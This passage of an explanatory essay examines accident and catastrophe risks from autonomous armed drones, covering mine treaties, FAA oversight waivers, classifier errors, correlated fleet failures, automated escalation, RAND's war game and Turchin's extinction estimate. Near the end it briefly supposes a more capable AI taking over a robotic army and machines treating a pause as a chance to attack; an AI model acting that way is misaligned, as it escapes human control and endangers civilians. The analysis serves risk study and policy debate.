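A waiting drone also threatens a much larger area than a mine does. If it has enough power left to fly for three minutes at 60 kilometres an hour, it can reach anything within three kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. Scharre notes that an autonomous weapon that no longer responds to commands can disrupt operations even if it never attacks anyone, and he compares the result to "accidental mining". The army that launched the drone would also have to keep its own troops away.

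The camera and computer use all the energy supplied by the solar panel in the last row, leaving none for flight. Running them only half the time would save 60 watt-hours a day, enough to fly for 12 minutes, or 10 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. Turchin also estimates that self-charging drones could move 10 kilometres a day. He suggests that such drones, if lost on a battlefield, could roam for a long time, unlike mines, which stay where people put them. Snow or dirt would cover the panel, rain would get into the motors, and the battery would age, so the drone would eventually break down, though nobody could predict when.

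Other sources of power would let a drone fly far more often. Companies already sell docking stations that recharge inspection drones between flights with nobody present. A 200-watt station would recharge the 100-watt-hour battery in half an hour, and the drone could fly for more than nine hours a day. Researchers have also built drones that clamp onto a power line and recharge from the magnetic field around it. If a line supplied 50 watts, each charge would take two hours, and the drone could fly for about three and a half hours a day.

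People can easily stop a drone that recharges at a docking station by switching off the station or programming it to hold the drone until somebody approves the next flight. A drone that recharges from a power line can take off again without approval, and the electricity company could cut off its supply only by cutting off everyone else on the line.

### An exhausted drone is still unexploded ordnance

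An empty battery stops a drone's motors and camera, but the warhead can still explode because it stores its own energy and needs only a fuze to trigger it. Some fuzes are mechanical or have their own power source, and a hard landing can leave one armed but not triggered. Someone who moves the drone, or a farmer who drives over it, may then set off the warhead. People who find a drone have no safe way to tell whether it is armed, so they must treat it as live and call a disposal team.

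Stray drones left several unexploded weapons behind in 2026. A Ukrainian drone that crashed in Finland in March carried an unexploded warhead, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. In May, Lithuanians found explosives near the wreckage of a suspected Ukrainian drone that nobody had detected when it entered the country. The two drones whose computers reporters examined in Zaporizhzhia had also failed to explode.

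Shooting a drone down can also leave an intact warhead on the ground, because the missile may destroy only the engine. A drone that misses its target or flies off course may therefore still be dangerous on the ground, regardless of whether a person or software was steering it.

### What the rules on mines require

Governments have dealt with weapons that go on working without anyone's control before. A sea mine with no anchor drifts with the current and explodes against whatever ship it touches, including a ferry. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague agreed a convention on such mines, which the US State Department reproduces. Its preamble said that it was impossible to forbid contact mines, so the convention restricted them:

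- an unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it
- an anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose
- a torpedo had to become harmless if it missed.

A drone could follow similar rules. A timer that starts when the link fails could disable the fuze, as could leaving the permitted area or missing the target. But an hour would be far too long for the timer. A mine drifting at two kilometres an hour travels two kilometres in that time, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in 72 seconds.

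The convention also had large gaps. It applied only when every country in a war had joined it, and countries without suitable mines merely had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

The modern rules on land mines are more precise. They belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains that the parties adopted these rules in 1996 after failing to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and that other negotiations then produced a treaty with such a ban. The protocol distinguishes three ways in which a mine can stop working. It can destroy itself (self-destruction), a built-in mechanism can make it inoperable (self-neutralisation), or a component it needs, such as a battery, can be irreversibly exhausted (self-deactivation).

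The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets figures for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and for hand-laid ones outside fenced and monitored areas. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs self-deactivation as a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. For 1,000 mines that exactly meet these limits, this means:

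| Time since laying | Mines that have not self-destructed | Mines that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 100 | 100 |
| 120 days | Up to 100 | 1 |

The backup has to disable 99 of the 100 mines in which self-destruction failed. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails in 1% of those, only 0.1% stay active. Two imperfect mechanisms can meet a strict standard this way, but only if the fault that stops one rarely stops the other. As many as 99 disabled mines could remain in the ground with their explosive inside. They should no longer react to a footstep, but a clearance team would still have to remove them.

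These are design requirements, so more mines may still work after the deadline in a real minefield. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to see about 3,000 mines in a row stop working on time before they could be confident that a design met the limit of one in 1,000.

The same percentages would be less reassuring for drones that can move, because one that travels 10 kilometres a day could be 1,200 kilometres away after 120 days. A solar-powered drone also might not meet the definition of self-deactivation, because a flat battery that a panel can recharge is not irreversibly exhausted. It could meet the definition if its fuze depended on a separate battery that nothing on board could recharge.

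The protocol may not cover such drones. It defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground or another surface and meant to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A landed drone that explodes when somebody walks past might fit that definition. One that takes off and chases a lorry is harder to classify, and one that is still circling when its program goes wrong is probably not a mine.

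The protocol also requires armies to record where they lay mines and to clear them without delay after the fighting ends. An army could similarly record each drone's launch site, permitted area and scheduled shutdown time. But if a drone had drifted off course without a link, as the missing Predators may have done, a clearance team would not know from those records where to look.

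## What civilian drones show about human oversight

Companies that fly civilian drones also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Their job is easier than an army's because their drones carry parcels or cameras instead of explosives, and usually nobody is trying to jam or deceive the drones. Their experience shows how much a remote supervisor can do under good conditions.

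### How a delivery flight runs by itself

Zipline, an American delivery company, flies an electric aeroplane that weighs less than 55 pounds, including about four pounds of cargo. A launcher sends it into the air, and a wire catches it when it returns. It also carries a parachute for emergencies, according to the *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States.

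Companies that want one pilot to fly several small drones at once, or to fly them out of sight, can ask the FAA to waive its ordinary rules. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for another delivery company, Manna, describes how such a flight works. Before take-off, the pilot surveys the site for obstacles, checks that the radio signal covers the whole route, and programs the route as a series of points. The drone then flies from point to point by itself, while a digital boundary keeps it inside the permitted area.

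The pilot's screen shows the drone's position, height, speed, battery and signal strength. An alarm warns the pilot if the drone crosses the boundary, loses its link or begins to perform badly. The pilot can take over and fly by hand, but the system must also be able to respond automatically, for instance by sending the drone home or making it hold its position. If the link fails, the drone follows a set route to regain contact, then begins its lost-link procedure if that does not work. If the main control system fails, an independent system must bring the drone down safely inside the permitted area.

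The right automatic response to a failure depends on where the drone is flying. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the radio signal may fail. The researchers focused on making the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure. They tested it in a laboratory and in a simulated mine with obstacles, including people. A drone that came down wherever it lost the signal could hit equipment, and the worst hazard the researchers listed was a fire or explosion.

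### How many drones one person may supervise

The FAA has approved very different numbers of drones per pilot. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by the American drone maker Skydio, reports that police in Las Vegas received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee four drones. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, may have six in the air per pilot, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. Delivery companies have received higher limits. The table compares Manna's waiver with three others, each titled *Certificate of Waiver* (FAA, 2025). One is for Zipline and two are for the delivery company Wing, the first of which ran from May to August and the second of which began in September.

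| Company | Start of waiver | Drones per pilot | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | May 2025 | 50 | Only where access is restricted to people taking part |
| Wing | September 2025 | 100 | Observers watch the airspace; no flights over crowds |
| Zipline | November 2025 | 10 | Restricted areas and observers; flights stop if satellite positioning fails |
| Manna | August 2026 | 10 | Parachute on each drone; no flights over crowds |

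Wing needs observers as well as one pilot for every 100 drones. It must post enough of them to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone, which could take many people if the drones are spread over a city. Wing's September waiver also bars the company from carrying other people's goods for payment when the drones are out of the pilot's sight, and the Zipline and Manna waivers ban such paid carriage altogether. The drones-per-pilot figures therefore do not apply to ordinary paid deliveries.

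The waivers leave much of the detail to the companies' applications, but their conditions suggest why the FAA accepts such high numbers. How busy a supervisor is depends on how often the drones need help. If each of *N* drones needs attention *k* times an hour, for *s* minutes each time, the supervisor has

*N* × *k* × *s*

minutes of work an hour. Suppose that 100 delivery drones each need three minutes of attention once every 50 hours. The pilot then has only six minutes of work an hour. A NASA working group on supervising several aircraft has listed "effects (or lack thereof)" of their number on workload as a topic, so specialists do not assume that every extra drone makes the job harder.

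The average is less useful when something affects all the drones at once. If satellite positioning failed across a city, 100 drones might need help in the same minute. That would be five hours of work for one pilot, so each drone must be able to make itself safe. All four waivers also require that a failure in one drone does not cause another to fail. A high limit therefore depends more on what the drones do without help than on how many a person can watch.

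The security drones raise a similar problem. Each can fly for up to eight hours a day, so one pilot could oversee at least 18 drones within Sunflower Labs' limit of six in the air at once, if the flights were spread evenly over the day. But if a storm set off alarms at all 18 sites, 12 of the drones would have to wait.

### The proposed American rule

Applying for separate waivers is slow, and Pilot Institute, which trains pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator who needs 20. On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal drew more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). A White House office began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December (AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In July a senior transport official said that the proposal was "very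 much what's coming" (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

The proposal divides a pilot's responsibilities between two people. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, while a flight coordinator would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator. The FAA would judge requests to fly several drones case by case, and Pilot Institute says that the manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators. Manufacturers have a reason to choose a high ratio, since customers save money by needing fewer coordinators.

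Coordinators would give the drones high-level commands instead of flying them directly. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry groups objected because this effectively rules out traditional control by a pilot. The FAA, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), reasons that the industry already relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight, partly because nobody is on board to take over.

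Manual control would help if the drone met a situation its software could not handle and the coordinator knew what was happening and had enough time to respond. It could make matters worse if the coordinator had been watching 50 drones and suddenly had to fly one of them. The current waivers let the pilot decide when manual flight is necessary. The proposal would remove that option, so it would need better evidence that the automatic responses work.

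Critics also think the coordinators would have too little training. Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone they oversee. In comments reported by DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute pointed out that airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, need 200 hours of training and a certificate. Pilot Institute sells training, so it has an interest in stricter requirements, but the comparison is still useful. Five hours may be enough to learn the controls, but a coordinator is unlikely to see many rare failures in that time unless the trainers simulate them.

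The proposed way of avoiding collisions has another weakness, which is that it relies on aircraft broadcasting their position. Drones would automatically detect and avoid aircraft that do so, but in many areas away from airports, other aircraft would have to give way to the drone. Pilot Institute notes that an aircraft might not be broadcasting because its equipment had failed. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 had a similar fault, which its crew did not know about. A small drone is much less dangerous than a Patriot missile, but in both cases the automated system depends on a signal that an aircraft may fail to send.

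### Reports that make accident rates possible

Under the proposal, companies would have to tell the FAA how many hours each drone had flown. They would also report unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, faults that sent a drone into an unauthorised area, and any flight that caused more than $500 of damage. Pilot Institute says companies would send flight data every month and report most incidents within ten days.

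The FAA could compare companies' accident rates if it had both incident counts and flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for drones that choose their own targets. Reports of harmless incidents are useful too, because a drone that lands in an empty field after losing its link may have the same fault as one that later lands on a road.

A large fleet also collects evidence quickly. If 100 drones each fly eight hours a day, they complete 3,000 hours in less than four days. If nobody loses control of a drone in that time, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about one loss of control per 1,000 hours, although those few days may not include a storm.

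Pilot Institute prefers Canada's system, in which companies report incidents to the manufacturer and the manufacturer sends the regulator a combined report each year. A manufacturer may notice that the same part has failed at several companies. But it also has a commercial reason to play down faults in its own product, and a dangerous pattern could continue for months before the annual report. Companies could avoid most of these problems by reporting incidents to both the manufacturer and the regulator.

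### When software has to judge what a drone sees

On 19 May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri took part in an exercise that tested two different tasks, following a route and deciding what a picture shows. The teams photographed the ground, combined the photographs into maps and sent these to a data manager. CLARKE, a classifier that American emergency teams had used after two hurricanes in 2024, then marked damaged buildings and roads. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues examined nine of the maps in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026). Some of these researchers had developed the software, and they also decided which labels were correct.

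There had been no disaster, so nearly all the roads were intact. The researchers expected the software to mark about 5% of the road length as damaged, or about 2.5 of roughly 50 kilometres, mainly because trees or building work hid parts of the road. It marked 35.3%, or nearly 18 kilometres. Even if that included all of the expected 2.5 kilometres, about 86% of the length it marked as damaged was marked wrongly. On one map, it marked nearly 80% of the road length as totally damaged.

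The classifier made errors mainly because the road maps did not line up with the photographs, so it often analysed the ground beside a road. Shadows and dark tar also caused errors. The researchers concluded that the road software was not ready for use. Their conclusion is convincing because it is unfavourable to their own product.

The researchers were more satisfied with the building software, which scored 0.834 on a measure called micro F1. If each building had exactly one label, about 83% of the labels were correct. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled every building as undamaged could have been right about 90% of the time. The exercise included so little damage that it was a weak test of the software, as the researchers acknowledge, and weapon tests that include almost no civilians are weak for the same reason.

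None of these mistakes would have appeared on a pilot's screen, because the drones had flown correctly. Normally, the data manager checks the results before emergency managers see them. Manzini and colleagues insist that the checker must be skilled in machine learning and do more than glance at the results. The emergency managers usually have no contact with the data manager or the drone teams, so if they received the wrong road map, they might unknowingly send ambulances the long way round.

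The errors were also unusually easy to notice in the exercise because everyone knew no disaster had damaged the roads. After a real hurricane, damage to a third of the roads might seem plausible. The checker would have to compare the labels with the photographs and know that shadows and badly aligned maps cause false reports. Experience from earlier disasters would also help. CLARKE performed poorly when emergency teams used it in Pennsylvania after Hurricane Debby, probably because its training pictures contained no mountains.

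Checking the results conflicts with getting them quickly. The software took about three and a half minutes per map, while uploading a map took around an hour, even over an undamaged wireless network. Running the software beside the drone team would save most of that time, but the team might not include anyone qualified to check the results. Armies face the same choice when they move target recognition onto a drone to avoid a slow or jammed link. In disaster work the check is usually worth keeping, since a ten-minute check would add little to an hour-long upload.

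### What an army could copy

An army could adopt the civilian reporting rules without weakening its drones. It could record flight hours, lost links and flights outside the permitted area, and send the records to a military safety office independent of the units flying the drones. The records could stay secret. They would show how often the simpler safeguards fail, but not how often drones attack the wrong target, because measuring that also requires finding out what each drone hit.

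Civilian regulators also approve risky flights in stages. Wing's waiver for 50 drones applied only in places closed to the public. Before using it, the pilot had to send the drones to set points and hold them there until someone had checked by sight that they were in position. The later waiver for 100 drones allowed flights over people. The waivers cover different operations, so the first was not necessarily a trial for the second. An army could still use a similar sequence, starting on an empty range, then moving to areas without civilians, and allowing use near civilians only if the earlier results justified it.

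Software updates would complicate this. Manna must test-fly a drone after any maintenance, including the software upgrades it needs to fly, before using it under the waiver again. An army that updates its drones every week could do the same, but a single flight would mainly test the steering, so the army would have to test the classifier separately.

Civilian drones' safe automatic responses are harder for armies to copy. Zipline must stop its flights as soon as possible if satellite positioning fails or becomes less accurate. The company loses some time and perhaps a customer. If an army followed the same rule, an enemy could ground its drones by jamming satellite signals. The army could instead let a drone fly home but not attack when its position is unreliable, but the enemy would still have prevented the attack.

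Landing also does less to make an armed drone safe. A delivery drone that parachutes into a field carries a harmless parcel, but an armed drone would still carry a live warhead. Civilian companies can keep bystanders away from places where drones take off and land, and the Zipline and Manna waivers require those two companies to notify people in the flight area. But an army can't usually warn civilians about an attack without also warning the enemy.

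The number of drones per person is the least useful civilian figure to copy. A civilian supervisor deals mainly with faults, while an operator who approves attacks must also judge every proposed target. In the earlier example, one operator would need just over two hours to check the classifier's 248 matches. If 100 armed drones produced that many matches every hour, the army would need three operators checking them without a break, while one pilot might still manage to supervise the flying.

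## How large an accident could become without general AI

The FAA's rule that one drone's failure must not make another fail gives little protection if every drone has the same fault. Because they run the same software, a hundred armed drones could all attack the wrong vehicles without affecting one another. Two automated forces could also trigger each other's attacks, or drones could keep attacking after the people who launched them had died or made peace. None of this requires general AI, but each route to a larger accident has limits.

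### One flaw in every copy

Scharre calls the harm that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together their aggregate damage potential. For a single drone, the number of wrong attacks is the smaller of *M*, its munitions, and *r* × *t*, its rate of attack multiplied by the time until somebody corrects it. If *N* drones share a flaw and all meet the conditions that trigger it, then

wrong attacks = *N* × (the smaller of *M* and *r* × *t*).

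A single-use drone can make only one wrong attack, but a fleet of 2,000 can make 2,000. A fleet of 500 reusable drones with four munitions each can make the same number.

Because an army launches its drones over time, the number of wrong attacks also depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. Suppose an army launches 1,000 single-use drones a day, and a software update makes the classifier mistake a common type of lorry for a tank. One drone in ten meets such a lorry and attacks it. The drones will make about 300 wrong attacks if investigators take three days to connect the reports and stop the launches, and about 4,900 if they take seven weeks.

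An average error rate does not show how large an accident could become. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target, the army should expect about ten wrong attacks and will almost never see more than 20. If there is instead a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every drone attack the wrong target, the average is still ten, but the number of wrong attacks will be either zero or 1,000.

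Scharre thinks thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But training can make people act more alike, as it did with the Patriot crews. The day after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. In earlier exercises, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

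The Patriot's record also shows how a large force can make a rare error likely. The coalition had 60 batteries. If each had been able to see all 41,000 coalition flights, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and the two mistaken shootings would amount to less than one per million encounters. But they made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements.

A whole fleet could attack the wrong targets even if its software worked correctly. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list a "wrong command to robotic army" among the dangers of AI that is good at only a few tasks. For example, an officer might enter the wrong search area and send it to every drone.

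An army could reduce the risk by giving each update to a few drones first, or by using several classifiers from different developers. But one event can disable safeguards that seem independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear power station, where the 2011 tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Different classifiers could likewise fail together if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

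### When two automated forces react to each other

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10% within minutes. In Scharre's account of this "flash crash", the American market regulator first blamed a program that took no account of price or time and sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. Other programs, which trade much faster than people can, reacted to the sale and drove prices down further. Researchers later disputed this explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

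Two drone forces could react to each other in a similar way. Suppose that side A answers each attack with *a* attacks of its own, and side B answers each of those with *b*. After both have replied, one attack has become

*a* × *b*

attacks. If this product is greater than one, the exchange grows until somebody stops it or one side runs out of drones. If both sides answer each attack with 1.5 and a reply comes every ten seconds, the 18th reply, after three minutes, consists of nearly 1,500 attacks. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to understand what is happening will be too late.

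After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price drops too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests a similar safeguard for military AI. But Scharre points out that nobody in a war can call "time out" for both sides, so each military has to build its own safeguard.

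Limiting retaliation on one side might be enough to end the exchange. If side A programmed its drones to make only one attack for every two it received, the product of the two sides' retaliation rates would fall to 0.75 and the attacks would die out, even if side B changed nothing. Side A might lose more drones before the attacks stopped, and side B's machines might respond to the restraint by attacking more. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird warns that machines programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a pause as a chance to attack.

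The comparison with the stock market exaggerates how fast most drones could escalate a conflict. Trading programs can exchange orders in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Scharre, writes that logistics constrain physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. An exchange too fast for people is therefore more likely between computer networks, forces very close together or forces with fast missiles than between cheap drones launched from far apart.

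A slower exchange could still escalate if people misunderstood how it began. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that people may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. A flaw in one side's drones could then lead the other side to retaliate.

### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research organisation, used a war game to study this kind of escalation for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

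Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. During an exercise at sea, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. China also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

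Up to this point in the game, nobody had died. The United States and Japan then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between countries, especially signals that a country wants to calm a conflict. Wong said the first human deaths made it "a different game".

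China left many decisions to AI but had people on its submarine, while the United States and Japan mostly let people decide and put machines in danger. RAND considered China's combination more likely to escalate, because machines made unexpected moves and the losses included human lives. However, this arrangement let China take the initiative.

In Fukuda's account, the United States and Japan sank the submarine because they had decided China's behaviour was unacceptable. Machines helped cause the misunderstanding, but people chose the attack that caused the first deaths. The game is therefore better evidence that automation can confuse an opponent than that machines could start a war by themselves within minutes. Fukuda also cautions that the outcome of a war game depends on its players.

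According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), the effect of replacing crews with machines on leaders' readiness to use lethal force "remains unclear". A government has less reason to retaliate after losing a drone than after losing a crew, but it may also be more willing to risk a drone.

The worst outcome would be a nuclear war. Laird imagines NATO using autonomous swarms around 2030 against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, to help drive back a Russian invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same systems, so its leaders might think NATO was trying to disarm them, and might use their nuclear weapons while they still could. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on such crises depends fundamentally on whether countries can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke think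 the links between military AI and nuclear weapons are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms are.

### Drones that outlast their commanders

Some weapons are meant to work even if the enemy has killed the leaders who ordered their use. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone that would cross the ocean and strike the American coast, presumably after an American attack had destroyed the Kremlin. It would need some autonomy because communicating under water is difficult. Unlike Status-6, which would go to a planned target, a drone running a fixed loop could keep looking for new targets after a ceasefire.

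A drone that recharges itself could continue for longest, but it would eventually break down. Turchin points out that a smartphone can work for years if somebody keeps charging it, but it lacks a drone's fragile moving parts. If a share *h* of the remaining drones breaks down each day and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number left from a fleet of *N* after *d* days is

*N* × (1 − *h*)^*d*.

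The table applies this to 10,000 drones, with invented rates of loss.

| Drones lost each day | Left after 30 days | Left after 90 days | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 424 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 7,397 | 4,047 | 255 |

At the higher rate, the danger would almost disappear within three months. At the lower rate, hundreds of drones would still be working after a year, enough to endanger a region but not the world. The number of working drones would fall more slowly, or grow, if factories and launch sites also kept running without people.

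### Turchin's calculation

In 2018 Turchin asked whether drones without general AI could kill everyone. He began with a deliberately unrealistic calculation in which ten billion people each faced one single-use drone costing $30, the price of a cheap camera drone at the time. The drones would cost $300 billion in total, assuming every one worked, reached a person and met no defences. In reality, small drones could fly for only about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres. Turchin concluded that the drones of 2018 posed no global risk.

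He then asked what would have to change. He assumed that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, which allows $10 per drone. Using a standard model of manufacturing costs, he estimated that making 1,000 times as many drones would cut the price of each to a seventh, a saving of about 18% each time production doubles. He thought these savings could eventually bring the price down to about $1.30.

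Turchin identified four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

- progress towards general AI is slow compared with progress in narrower AI and in manufacturing
- manufacturers can make drones very cheaply, for less than $1 each
- defences against drones lag behind the drones
- militaries develop drone swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

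Turchin sets the first condition because a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might otherwise arrive before anyone could build so many drones. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin allows a price of up to $10 but also requires a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps reached with the help of other drones.

He estimated the chance of human extinction through drones alone at about 1%, but did not calculate this figure from the four conditions. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 32% to give a 1% chance that all four hold. But they are probably linked, since an arms race would encourage both mass production and swarms aimed at civilians.

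Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes. In a world war, they could add to the destruction from nuclear and biological weapons and help cause civilisation to collapse. He wrote that humanity could survive even if drones killed nine people in ten.

### What has changed since 2018

Onboard computing has changed the most. Turchin wrote that the best self-driving systems used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and he expected a suitable chip to be at least five to ten years away. By 2026 some Russian attack drones carried boards that cost about $100. A military no longer needs a technical breakthrough to have drones that recognise targets, although recognising a petrol station's propane tanks is easier than driving a car through a city.

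These prices do not support Turchin's expectation of cheaper drones. A $100 board costs ten times what he allowed for a whole drone, and ten billion boards would cost $1 trillion. He also relied on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. According to Maas and colleagues, consumers bought about five million in 2020, and forecasters expected sales of 9.6 million a year by 2030. At the 2020 rate, making ten billion drones would take 2,000 years.

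Long-range drones have become common in the war in Ukraine, and those that strayed into Estonia had flown several hundred kilometres. However, these are much larger and more expensive than the drones in Turchin's calculation, which would weigh around 100 grams, so their range does not show that a $10 drone could travel 1,000 kilometres.

Governments have moved partway towards his fourth condition. In 2026 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that American planners were focusing more on uncrewed systems that are much cheaper and faster to build than advanced warships and aircraft. But the planners want these weapons to deter or defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan, not to kill civilians.

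### What limits the harm

Maas and colleagues consider a less extreme catastrophe, in which at least a million people die across several regions within a few years. They think drone swarms are unlikely to cause one in the near term, partly because militaries buy too few drones and already have more destructive weapons. They cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

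The war in Ukraine has weakened the argument about supply. In June 2026 alone, Ukraine carried out about 100 times as many successful drone strikes as there were attack drones in that ten-year estimate, which probably left out small, cheap models. At that rate, a million deaths would take five months even if every strike killed one person. People would have time to stop launching drones once they recognised an accident, but in a war they might not want to.

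Small drones also face physical limits. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, Aguirre (2020) estimated in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that mass production could cut the price of a small armed drone to about $100. A commenter replied that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer models with a range of one to eight kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The commenter also argued that many people would be indoors, others would take cover once they heard the alarm, and the drones would soon run out of energy.

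Turchin expects defences to cost more than the drones and to arrive too late, because nobody can build a defence against a weapon that does not exist yet. The critic replies that defenders can use improved drones too. Events in 2026 support both views, since Ukraine's Octopus can intercept attack drones but NATO jets could not shoot down one stray drone over Lithuania. A defence can keep an accident local without stopping every drone, but one that stops most attacks by today's drones might fail against a much larger number.

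### Are these weapons a distraction?

Some people who worry about AI think campaigns against autonomous weapons distract from a greater danger. Turchin cites Bogosian's 2017 essay *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* for the argument that such weapons cannot threaten humanity's existence, while a superintelligent AI could. People who accept this argument would rather spend limited time and money on controlling more capable systems.

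Turchin replies that the two dangers are linked. Once a large robotic army exists, a simple program could turn it against people, so the catastrophe could happen before superintelligence is developed. A more capable AI could also take over the same army.

Aguirre made a different argument, that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing general AI. In both cases, rival countries have to agree on limits while each fears falling behind, and developers have to control systems that may behave unpredictably. He regarded autonomous weapons as the easiest place to start because they were unpopular and few companies yet depended on selling them. He was most concerned about weapons that target people, and thought autonomous defences against missiles should generally remain legal.

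Aguirre's critic doubted that a ban would teach governments how to develop general AI safely, and asked what they had learned from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Aguirre thought the treaty banning biological weapons was a better comparison. The critic also predicted that agreement would become harder as AI weapons became more useful in battle. The weak mandate that states agreed in Geneva in November 2026 supports that prediction. But it also gave them two more years to practise negotiating, which was part of what Aguirre wanted.

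The largest disagreement is about nuclear war. Aguirre cites estimates that the chance of one between major powers over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%, and assumes that it would kill one to seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons made such a war 10% more likely, for example by raising a 5% chance to 5.5%, they would cause between 500,000 and about 140 million additional deaths on average.

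The critic weighed this against the soldiers and civilians whom autonomous weapons might save. If the weapons cut the 87,000 annual deaths in wars involving states by a quarter, they would save about 650,000 lives over 30 years, slightly more than Aguirre's lowest figure. At his highest estimates, an increase of only 0.05% in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out the benefit. The critic thought 10% was too pessimistic, because a clash that destroyed only machines would be less likely to escalate, but nobody has measured this effect.
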